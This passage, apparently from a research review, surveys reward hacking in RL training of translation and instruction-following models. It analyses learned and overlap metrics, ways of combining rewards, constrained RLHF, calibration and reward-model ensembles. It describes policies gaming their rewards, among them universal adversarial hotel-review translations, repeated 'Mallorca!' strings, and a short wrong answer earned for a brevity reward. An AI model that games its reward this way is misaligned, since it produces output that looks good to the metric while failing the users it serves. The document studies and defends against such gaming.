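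Researchers have begun to evaluate translations with more than the metric that selected them. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects translations with COMETKiwi alone, then scores them with five other metrics, all of which use reference translations. People also rate the English-to-Japanese translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that select translations with a metric. In the 2025 WMT competition, the human ranking overrides the automatic one.

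### Two readings of a fall in BLEU

BLEU shares few flaws with COMET, so a fall in BLEU during training on COMET may be a sign that the policy is dropping or inventing content. BLEU also falls, with no loss of quality, when the policy moves from near copies of the reference to free but faithful translations, such as candidate B in the opening example, which scored zero. Pombal and colleagues accept that overlap scores may be biased against systems tuned on learned metrics, and they leave open how much of the disagreement between the two kinds of metric reflects real differences in quality.

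Other evidence is needed to tell whether a policy is paraphrasing or exploiting the reward. A paraphrasing policy should still score well on learned metrics built on a different network, and it should write a different translation for each source sentence. A reader can also check whether the translations are good. With these checks, the two cases are easy to tell apart when a policy collapses, but harder when BLEU falls by a few points.

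### Seven runs from one starting model

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained a small translation model by imitation and then continued with minimum risk training, using a different metric in each run. The candidates for each source sentence were the model's 12 most probable translations, as found by beam search. Besides the metrics introduced earlier, they used UniTE, a learned metric built on the same pretrained network as COMET. They ran UniTE both with the reference alone and with the source added, so the six metrics gave seven runs for each of six language directions.

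The table shows results for English-to-German translation. Each row compares the starting model with the point where the run's own metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

| Reward | Steps to peak | Reward's own change | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | 100 | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
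| BARTScore | 1,950 | +92% | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |
| BLEURT | 5,750 | +15% | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |
| COMET | 550 | +13% | −15% | −3% | +1.7% | +13% |
| UniTE, reference only | 400 | +19% | −32% | −12% | −0.4% | +2.7% |
| UniTE, source and reference | 600 | +22% | −39% | −15% | −2.4% | −4.3% |

With BLEURT as the reward, the policy learned to output hotel reviews. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, it produced one garbled German review 689 times and a near-identical version 386 times, together 36% of its output. The review praises the hotel's location and staff twice and contains a non-word built from "help" and "helpful". It scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a wish for sunshine. Ordinary training had produced a universal adversarial translation, meaning a text that scores highly whatever the reference.

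Paraphrase cannot explain this. Yan and colleagues also computed the entropy of the sentence frequencies, which is highest when no output repeats. The human translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences. The BLEURT-trained policy's outputs had 6.58 bits, the same as about 96 equally common sentences.

Training on BARTScore also made the policy collapse, in five of the six language directions. From German to English, the two most frequent outputs were strings of "Mallorca!" of different lengths, which appeared 141 and 137 times. For translation into English, Yan and colleagues scored the output against the reference and the reference against the output. For other target languages, they used only the probability of the output given the source. The policy collapsed under both versions, so the lack of a reference was not the only cause.

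BLEURT's failure depended on the target language. From English to Chinese, BLEU fell by 97% while BLEURT rose by 29%. From English to Finnish, BLEU fell by half. Into English, BLEU did not collapse, falling by only 1% to 7%. The runs into English also peaked after 100 to 550 steps, while those out of English took 1,400 to 5,750. BLEURT can still be exploited when translating into English, since Pang and colleagues found that training on it from German to English produced more and more repetition.

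### Why hotels?

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel reviews to the translation data. The English–German training set contains many near-identical sentences about clean, comfortable rooms and friendly staff. A model trained on them can easily produce such a sentence whatever the source is about, so the policy could already produce them when training on the reward began.

That explains why the policy could write hotel reviews, but not why BLEURT scored them so highly. Yan and colleagues suspect the cause is BLEURT's training data, which includes rated translations from similar sources and many synthetic pairs. Synthetic data may add noise that makes a network less likely to penalize such text. They did not test this by retraining BLEURT or removing the reviews, so this part of their explanation is a conjecture.

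They blame BARTScore's design, because repetitive strings of simple words are easy to generate and a score based on generation probability tends to favour them. When they used only the probability of the reference given the output, the policy instead learned universal suffixes, which are fixed strings it could append to a correct translation without lowering the score.

Adding some imitation to the training prevented the collapse. Yan and colleagues combined the two losses as

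$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}$$

with BLEURT as the reward. The best results came at λ = 0.4 and 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore held steady and the learned metrics rose. Stopping the pure BLEURT run before its collapse gave larger gains on the learned metrics, but BLEU and BERTScore fell. Paulus and colleagues had found a similar benefit for summaries trained on ROUGE, so imitation seems to restrain both kinds of reward.

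### What the stable runs are worth

BLEU looks like the safest reward in the table because training on it had little effect. Yan and colleagues had already chosen the starting model for its BLEU score on validation data, and further training on BLEU never improved it from English to German. Across all six directions, the largest gain was 0.3 points, and every run peaked within 200 steps. BLEU's stability is therefore weak evidence that it is robust. BERTScore's good results are weak evidence for the same reason, since its runs all peaked within 300 steps.

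COMET's stability is better evidence, because the policy did change. BLEU fell from 28.4 to 24.2, while COMET rose by 13% and UniTE by about 10%. UniTE uses the same pretrained network as COMET, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics with a common network tend to move together. BLEURT, which uses a different network, rose by 1.7%, but it also gives high scores to hotel reviews in this translation direction. These figures could reflect better, freer translations, modest exploitation, or both. This version of COMET was trained on expert error annotations, and versions of that type missed the most wrong numbers in Amrhein and Sennrich's test, so its score might barely change if the policy had started to make more mistakes with numbers.

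UniTE deserves more suspicion than Yan and colleagues give it when they group it with COMET as possibly superior and more robust. In one translation direction, training with UniTE as the reward, given both source and reference, lowered BLEU by 11 points to 17.3 and also lowered BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET. If the policy had only been paraphrasing, COMET should have held steady, because it shares a network with UniTE. COMET rose in the other five directions, so the problem may be specific to this one.

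Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reveal a flaw common to all the metrics. Nobody rated the translations, although the two collapses were clear enough without ratings.

### COMET against BLEU as a translation reward

In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) judged learned rewards more favourably. They tuned T5-Large, a general text model, for translation, then trained it with PPO using BLEU, COMET or the reference-free COMET-QE as the reward. They concluded that the two learned metrics, COMET and COMET-QE, suit reinforcement learning better than BLEU does.

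Their data came from four collections, two of them large and noisy. For these two they used COMET-QE to pick the cleanest sentence pairs, 500,000 in the case of English to German. The results there were:

| Reward | BLEU | COMET | COMET-QE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.45 | 85.5 | 42.0 | 75.9 |
| BLEU | 35.55 | 86.8 | 45.0 | 76.1 |
| COMET | 35.90 | 86.7 | 44.1 | 75.7 |
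| COMET-QE | 35.96 | 86.7 | 44.7 | 75.9 |

Ramos and colleagues stress that training on COMET or COMET-QE gave higher BLEU than training on BLEU, and suggest that learned metrics provide a more effective signal. But the lead is at most 0.41 points, and in the same table the BLEU-trained model scored highest on the learned metrics. On the large English-to-French collection, the model trained on COMET scored 0.36 BLEU points higher than the one trained on BLEU, while the model trained on COMET-QE scored 0.01 lower. On the two smaller collections, the BLEU reward did about as well as the others. The choice of training data mattered more. With COMET as the reward, BLEU from English to German ranged from 33.60 to 35.90 depending on how they filtered the sentence pairs.

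Metric interference also affects this evaluation, because COMET-QE filtered the data, served as a reward, and then scored the results. Ramos and colleagues name BLEURT as the metric independent of their rewards. They tested three rewards on four collections, and BLEU and COMET rose over the starting models in all 12 comparisons. BLEURT rose in one, stayed level in two and fell in nine, though never by more than 0.6 points. Falls this small may be noise or a quirk of BLEURT, but they could also be an early sign of exploitation, and they occurred under all three rewards.

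Selecting outputs with the same metrics raised the scores much more than reinforcement learning did. Choosing among 100 candidates with COMET raised COMET from 85.5 to 88.0 and lowered BLEU by 1.9. Choosing with COMET-QE raised COMET-QE from 42.0 to 53.8 and lowered BLEU by 4.0. Ramos and colleagues interpret the broad gains from reinforcement learning as better generalization. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning optimized the metrics less strongly, since it raised COMET by only 1.2.

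Under the stronger pressure, some of the translations COMET selected repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. For the headline 'Croatia: "We are letting the refugees through"', the chosen German text was correct but repeated the quotation over and over. The policy trained with COMET-QE, combined with COMET selection, translated the quotation only once. So although COMET worked well in Yan and colleagues' runs, it may not in a setup that searches more widely than 12 beam candidates.

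### BLEU as a reward for instruction following

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU agrees with human preferences nearly as often as strong reward models do, even on open-ended requests, where good answers can have few words in common. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and choose one, and left out ties. Since the site has no reference answers, they had several language models write some.

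With five references, BLEU gave the higher score to the answer the user had chosen in 74.2% of cases. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series did so in 76.7%. For the 27-billion-parameter model in the same series, Chang and colleagues report 77.6% in their analysis and 75.6% in their introduction, and both figures remain in the final conference version. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the user's choice 65.1% of the time. With 889 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so it is hard to tell whether the reward models did better than BLEU.

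Chang and colleagues also put BLEU and a reward model's scores on a common scale and averaged them. Even with a single reference, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average matched human judgments more often than either score alone, so the two scores' errors must be partly different.

BLEU's agreement depends heavily on the references. One reference from Claude or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, which is worse than judging by length. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a stronger model but gave only 69.5%. Its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being judged, so most of their n-grams could not match. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look quite different.

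### Training on BLEU and on a reward model

Chang and colleagues used GRPO to train three base models, which their developers had not yet trained as assistants, with either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the reward. The Llama model was first trained to imitate 50,000 examples because it could barely handle chat prompts. For each base model, they then selected the 5,000 prompts from those examples on which its answers had the lowest BLEU, and trained on them once. BLEU used one existing reference per prompt. People had written 45% of the references in the full set, and language models had written the rest.

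The table gives averages over four benchmarks of user requests, with the language model GPT-4.1 mini as the judge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's own assistant version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

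Training with BLEU produced average scores close to those from the reward model for two of the three models, and 2.4 points lower for the third. The BLEU-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher than the version trained with the reward model on ArenaHard v2 (12.8 against 12.2) and WildBench (65.4 against 64.9), but much lower on MT-Bench (70.8 against 76.8). Random rewards brought no meaningful gain, so the improvement did not come from the algorithm alone.

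Imitation is the harder baseline to beat. One pass over the data takes GRPO 1,250 steps, because it samples eight answers per prompt. When imitation training ran for the same number of steps on the same references, it beat training on BLEU by 1.2 points on one model and 3.9 on another, and trailed by 0.1 on the third. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between such different methods is entirely fair. Still, it seems the policy could have learned much of what it learned from BLEU by copying the references.

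They also tried combining BLEU with the reward model, in a smaller run with 1,000 prompts. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.9 with the combined reward, 45.3 with BLEU alone, and 44.1 with the reward model alone. The combination had agreed with people most often, but it didn't train a better policy. With only one run for each reward, differences this small are weak evidence about which is best, but there is no sign that combining them helped.

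### Facts and human preferences

The most interesting result concerns accuracy. Chang and colleagues evaluated the Qwen2.5-7B versions with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into factual claims and checks each one against web search results. Its overall score balances the share of claims that the search supports with the number of supported claims:

| Questions | Imitation (one pass), overall | Reward model, overall | BLEU, overall | Reward model, claims supported | BLEU, claims supported |
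|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 | 56.0% | 63.9% |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 81.6% | 84.9% |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 | 45.0% | 49.4% |

The BLEU-trained policy had a larger share of supported claims than the policy trained on the reward model on all three sets, by 3 to 8 points. On FreshQA its answers were about half as long, so it also made fewer claims. A plausible reason for the larger share is that BLEU rewards an answer for stating the same facts as the reference.

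VeriScore is a held-out judge, but it also has flaws. When asked about the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained policy named Kane Tanaka and gave a wrong date of birth. VeriScore accepted the claim that she was the oldest living person as of October 2023 but rejected the claim that she was alive then. It both accepted and rejected the claim that she had lived through the Great Depression. It also counted general remarks about the wars and inventions of her lifetime as supported claims, although they did not help answer the question.

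Two people compared 120 pairs of answers, one from the BLEU-trained policy and one from the policy trained on the reward model. Both were co-authors of the paper, but they had not set up the task or seen any outputs before. They did not know which policy had written which answer. The first judged the BLEU policy's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the second in 52.5%. Excluding ties, the reward-model policy won 96 of the 240 judgements and the BLEU policy won at most 87, since at least one judge declared a tie in 57 of the pairs. The result is consistent with equal quality, as Chang and colleagues conclude, but it does not favour BLEU. The judges' agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

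Before this comparison, Chang and colleagues removed one quirk of the trained models. The Qwen models trained on BLEU began 27% to 52% of their answers with "Certainly!", and those trained on the reward model began 35% to 71% with "Sure!". Fewer than 1% of the references contain "Certainly!", so BLEU hardly rewarded it. They think GRPO amplified a habit already latent in the base models, so a policy can pick up odd behaviour in training without exploiting the reward.

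The optimization pressure was low throughout. Training used 5,000 prompts with eight answers each, or 40,000 samples, none longer than 512 tokens. On the benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter policy's answers averaged 686 tokens, so many were longer than any answer BLEU had scored in training. The run with 1,000 prompts ended at 45.3 and the one with 5,000 at 44.6, which suggests that the gains had already levelled off. These runs don't show whether quality would have declined with ten or a hundred times as much training.

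### Why the results differ

The two studies started from models with different amounts left to learn. Yan and colleagues used a finished translation system chosen for high BLEU, while Chang and colleagues used base models that sometimes ignored the request. When asked for headlines about a bio-energy discovery, Qwen2.5-7B replied with Python code for counting fruit in baskets. Even a crude count of shared words can score that answer below a relevant one. Distinguishing between two competent answers is harder, but a reward only needs to do that once the policy has stopped making obvious mistakes.

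BLEU is also less erratic for long answers than for translations. A translation reward usually compares one sentence with one human translation, so a single change of wording can remove most of the score. An answer of several hundred tokens contains far more n-grams. Unsuitable references can still ruin the signal. When Gemini wrote the references for the 1,000-prompt run, the trained policy averaged 34.6, hardly better than the untrained model's 34.3. Those references averaged about 670 tokens, while the policy could write no more than 512 in training.

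In Chang and colleagues' comparison, BLEU also had a reference and the Skywork model did not. One of their smaller runs helps separate this advantage from the effect of counting words. With five references per prompt, the policies trained on BERTScore and BLEU both averaged 44.2. Access to a good answer may therefore matter more than how the score compares it with the output.

The amount of training is harder to compare because a step changes the policy by a different amount in each run. In English-to-German translation, BLEURT's score peaked after 5,750 steps and COMET's after 550, while Chang and colleagues stopped at 1,250 steps of a different algorithm. The KL distance that Gao and colleagues used would put the runs on one scale, but these studies measure training in steps, passes or minutes.

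The experiments differ most in how the outputs were judged. The translations were scored with other metrics, some of them closely related to the reward. A language model from OpenAI judged most of the instruction-following answers, and OpenAI's models had also written some of the references, which could favour the policies trained on those references. Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that language-model judges give higher scores to output from their own model family. The effect was probably small here, because training on references from OpenAI's o4-mini led to an average score of 42.9, compared with 42.4 for references from Claude. People compared only the 120 pairs of answers and rated none of the translations from the policies trained on BLEU, BLEURT or COMET.

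## Ways to combine two rewards, and when a combination can be exploited

Chang and colleagues put the BLEU and reward model scores on a common scale and averaged them. There are other ways to combine two rewards, and the choice affects which outputs a policy can exploit. In the formulas below, r₁ is the word-overlap score and r₂ is the learned score, both between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Formula | What a high-scoring output needs |
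|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ | a high total; a gain on one score can make up for a loss on the other |
| Product | r₁ · r₂ | fairly high scores on both; a zero on either gives zero |
| Minimum | min(r₁, r₂) | a high score on whichever of the two is lower |
| Gate | r₂ if r₁ ≥ τ, otherwise 0 | an overlap of at least τ, then the highest possible learned score |
| Constraint | maximize E[r₂] subject to E[r₁] ≥ θ | a high learned score, while the policy's overlap stays at θ or above on average |

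Some of these rules work only if the scores are on suitable scales. Multiplying the scores fails when both are negative, as COMET and BLEURT scores can be, because the product is positive. BLEU without smoothing is often exactly zero for a single sentence, which makes the product zero whatever the learned score is. Taking the minimum requires scores with similar ranges. If BLEU ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 and the learned score from 0.8 to 0.9, the minimum is always BLEU.

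Training usually enforces a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier μ, a weight that changes as training proceeds:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\mathbb E[r_2]+\mu\,(\mathbb E[r_1]-\theta)$$

The weight on overlap rises while the average overlap score is below the minimum θ and falls while it is above, so the policy always trains on a weighted sum whose weights change during training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this approach, with one main reward and a minimum level for each of the others, as widely studied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two more options. A lexicographic rule uses the second score only to break ties on the first. Developers can also train several policies with different trade-offs and choose among them afterwards.

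### An invented example

Suppose a reference contains the word "not", and a policy can choose among five translations. All the numbers are invented. The last two columns show gates with a threshold of 0.5, and bold marks the highest value in each scoring column.

| Candidate | True quality | Overlap | Learned | Sum | Product | Minimum | Overlap, if learned ≥ 0.5 | Learned, if overlap ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
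| Faithful near copy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.80** |
| Good paraphrase | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Universal sentence | 0 | 0.02 | **0.92** | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Scrambled reference words | 0.05 | **0.95** | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Near copy without "not" | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.78 | **1.63** | **0.66** | **0.78** | **0.85** | 0.78 |

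Overlap alone would select the scrambled words, and the learned score alone would select the universal sentence. None of the combinations selects either, because each of these outputs scores high on only one reward. But the sum, the product, the minimum and the first gate all select the translation that reverses the meaning. Both rewards fail to penalize the missing "not", so no formula that uses only these two numbers can reliably detect it. The second gate selects a faithful translation, but only because its learned score is 0.02 higher.

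Tricks that fool only one score can also exploit a sum, if the gain in that score outweighs the loss in the other. In this example, the universal sentence wins when the learned score has more than 86% of the total weight, and the scrambled words win when overlap has more than 87%. Between those limits, the translation that drops the negation wins, so no choice of weights selects a good translation. This result depends on the example's numbers. If the faithful near copy scored slightly better, it would win for some weights.

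A constraint that applies to every output works like the second gate here, but a constraint on the policy's average is weaker. Suppose every input offers the same five choices and θ is 0.5. The policy can write the universal sentence for 42% of inputs and drop the negation for the rest. Its average overlap is 0.50, which meets the constraint. Its average learned score is 0.84, higher than the 0.80 it would get by always writing the faithful near copy.

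Every combination also scores the good paraphrase too low, and the sum ranks it below the scrambled words. A strict rule such as the minimum gives more protection against exploits, because a bad output gets a high reward only if both scores are too high. However, it also gives a good output a low reward if either score is too low.

### When one score pays for another

During training, a model can exploit a sum of two rewards, even with ordinary weights, if one is much easier to raise than the other. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning, describes a reward that added points for good conduct, such as grounding an answer in evidence, to a score for correctness. The model could earn the conduct points even when its answer was wrong. Because these points were often easier to earn, it learned to collect them at the expense of correctness.

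*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that adding up rewards can undermine the main goal even when every reward measures what it should. In its example, a small model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the model answered 1, using eight tokens. The right answer is 4. Both rewards were accurate, since the model earned the reward for a short answer but not the one for a correct answer. With a gate instead of a sum, the model worked through the problem and answered 4.

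*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies the same weakness in rubric rewards, in which a judge marks an answer against a checklist and a program adds up the marks. An answer that fails a critical item can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. One alternative is to group items and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every item in it. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) still adds the rewards, but first reshapes each one around a minimum acceptable level, so that a very low score reduces the total more and raising an already good score adds less.

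*SAIL-RL* (2025) compared adding rewards with multiplying them when training a model to answer questions about images. The rewards covered the model's decision whether to reason at length, its reasoning and its final answer. With scores of 0 or 1, multiplying works as a gate, because any zero makes the whole reward zero. Multiplying raised accuracy on three benchmarks by 2.3 to 3.3 points over adding, for example from 46.1% to 49.4% on MathVision. This is evidence that gating helps when every part is necessary for a good answer. Gating on word overlap is riskier, because a good translation doesn't need high overlap.

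When a reward adds an overlap score to a learned score, the learned score will often be easier to raise. Yan and colleagues clearly raised COMET by training on it, but barely raised BLEU when they trained on that instead. Training on the sum of the two from the same starting point would probably raise the reward mostly through COMET.

### How scale sets the weights

The weights in the formula are not the weights that matter in GRPO. GRPO compares outputs within a group, so a score influences training only through its variation there. Suppose a developer adds overlap and a learned score with equal weights. Within a group, overlap has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the learned score one of 0.03, and the two are independent. Overlap then supplies

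$$\frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2+0.03^2}=\frac{0.0100}{0.0109}\approx 92\%$$

of the variance in the total, so the supposedly equal mixture is close to training on overlap alone. Multiplying the learned score by 3.3 would give the two equal influence.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved the general version. For independent rewards and a large group, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. In this example the correlations are 0.96 for overlap and 0.29 for the learned score. Their remedy is to normalize each reward within the group before adding:

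$$A_g=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_i(q,o_g)-\text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

Here R_i(q, o_g) is reward i for output g to prompt q. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever its original scale.

They tested this on English-to-Japanese translation with two rewards, BLEURT and a formula for how easy Japanese text is to read. GPT-4o-mini judged accuracy and readability together and compared each trained model's translations with those of its starting model:

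| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Wins against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| | plain sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | normalized separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | none | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| | plain sum | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | normalized separately | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | none | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| | plain sum | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
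| | normalized separately | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

With the plain sum, Llama first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. For a sentence about technology and working from home, it wrote an English paraphrase that scored 0.99 on readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The Japanese output from the separately normalized run scored 0.40 and 0.69. The English text has the higher sum, 1.56 to 1.09, because using the wrong language lowered its BLEURT score by only 0.12.

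Separate normalization did better for all three models. With Qwen, the judge preferred the translations from separate normalization 88.8% of the time, even though the two rewards hardly changed. The improvement must come from something the average rewards don't show, or from the judge's preferences.

*GDPO* (2026) also normalizes each reward separately, to keep information that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two outputs, and the rewards for format and correctness are each 0 or 1. If one output earns only the format reward and the other earns nothing, the totals are 1 and 0. If the first output earns both rewards instead, the totals are 2 and 0. GRPO gives the first output the same advantage in both cases, whereas separate normalization gives it twice the advantage when it earns both rewards. *GDPO* then normalizes the combined advantages across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards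 doesn't make the updates larger.

But equal influence isn't always desirable. If all the translations in a group are about equally good, their learned scores may differ only by noise, and dividing by the tiny spread of those scores gives that noise as much influence as real differences in word overlap.

### Holding each reward at a target

Even well-balanced rewards can stop tracking quality if training pushes them far enough. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried to find the level at which this happens for each reward and hold the policy there. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, a word-overlap score. The other was a learned intent score, based on a classifier that checked whether the line had the same purpose as the reference, such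 as asking a question or giving information.

They first trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty. In both cases a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from METEOR and intent together. It peaked at different METEOR and intent levels than they had found for each reward alone, so the level at which to stop increasing one reward depends on the level of the other. In the main experiments they set targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

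The best-performing method kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each reward to meet its target exactly:

$$\max_\pi\;-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[r_i]=\theta_i\;\text{ for each reward } i$$

The weight on a reward rises when the reward is below its target and can become negative when the reward is above it. An exact target therefore keeps the policy from pushing the reward too high or letting it stay too low, whereas a minimum level would only keep the reward from staying too low.

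This method scored higher than PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues chose those weights from ten trial runs. It was also more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets set 10% too low made the evaluation score level off early, and targets set 10% too high led to over-optimization. Targets from the joint surface worked better than targets found separately. When the method set only minimum levels, intent kept rising past its target and the final score was slightly lower. Maximizing the weighted sum with a cap on each reward did worse, probably because the weights swung back and forth.

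The experiment scored conversations automatically, without human ratings. Half of the score came from BLEU, computed in two ways, and ROUGE-2, and the other half from measures of variety and length. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose this score so that over-optimizing either reward would lower it, and did not intend it as a model of human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that targets help when developers can measure what they want, but the levels of 0.23 and 0.48 are weak evidence of where METEOR or intent stops tracking human judgement. A later reimplementation in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a single learned reward and again needed a gold model to find the turning point.

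Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, take the target from a good example instead. Their method, reward calibration from demonstrations, scores an output y by how close its reward comes to that of a demonstration y_d for the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{cal}}(x,y)=-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

A reward above the demonstration's costs as much as one equally far below. With several rewards, they calibrate each one, rescale it to a common mean and spread, and add the results. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a preference reward model and a second reward for brevity. The demonstrations were summaries that human annotators had preferred:

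| Training | Reward-model score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 |
| Reward model, maximized | 5.64 | 95 |
| Reward model, calibrated | 4.17 | 138 |
| Both rewards, weighted sum with tuned weight | 4.68 | 50 |
| Both rewards, calibrated | 4.23 | 39 |

Calibrating both rewards produced summaries that matched the demonstrations, without any search for a good weight. A language model judged the summaries from the tuned sum to be just as close to the demonstrations overall, so the main benefit of calibration was avoiding the tuning. In a separate test on film reviews, maximizing a sentiment score without a KL penalty lowered the text's naturalness rating to almost zero, and calibration prevented this exploitation.

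Calibration restricts only the properties that some reward measures. The summaries in the third row of the table matched the demonstrations' reward model score but were more than three times as long. Many different texts can earn the same score, including bad texts that the reward model overrates.

Calibration also works poorly for overlap scores. If the demonstration is the reference itself, its overlap score is 1, the maximum, so matching the demonstration's score means maximizing overlap. A developer would need a second human text for each prompt to measure how much two good answers normally overlap.

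### What averaging cannot remove

An ensemble combines several reward models trained for the same purpose, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, with different random seeds. They used a larger gold model as the standard, as Gao and colleagues had done, and in some runs reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among raters. Besides the mean and the minimum, they tried subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

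$$R(q,a)=\bar R(q,a)-\lambda\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i(q,a)-\bar R(q,a)\big)^2$$

Here R̄ is the mean of the k scores for answer a to prompt q. The mean can still be high when one member greatly overrates an answer, but the other two rules limit this effect.

With noisy labels and best-of-n sampling, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models. Averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to over-optimization, but taking their minimum or penalizing disagreement did not, even with 12,500 samples per prompt. PPO over-optimized under all the rules unless Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough with the minimum or the disagreement penalty, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

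Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real human preferences. They varied the seed in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning, pretraining five networks at each of three sizes and fine-tuning each one five times. Reward models from different pretraining runs were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two of them picked different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of such models worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by an ensemble's mean reward beat the starting model's 90% of the time when the ensemble's members differed in pretraining and 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model.

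The policies still found exploits that worked on every reward model in the ensemble. In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the posts became about twice as long. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models in an ensemble give usefully different scores in borderline cases but can all make the same errors on text unlike their training data.

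A word-overlap score could catch some of these exploits, because they would probably lower the overlap if the references are short, contain numbers and are rarely lists. This is the best argument for combining a learned score with an overlap score rather than with another learned score. It doesn't apply to negation, which both kinds of score handle badly.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the value of different mistakes into a formula. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

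$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 1.67 independent ones, and no number of such judges is worth more than two.

They also proved that choosing the output with the highest average score from the judges, instead of the truly best of K outputs, loses at most 2√(2v log K) in expected quality, where v measures the size of the averaged error. Averaging two equally good judges with independent errors halves v, so the bound for 10,000 outputs is the same as the bound for 100 outputs with one judge. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the number of outputs can rise only to about 460 before the bound gets worse. But v has to account for rare large errors, so a variance measured on ordinary outputs, with no universal translations among them, could make a search look much safer than it is.

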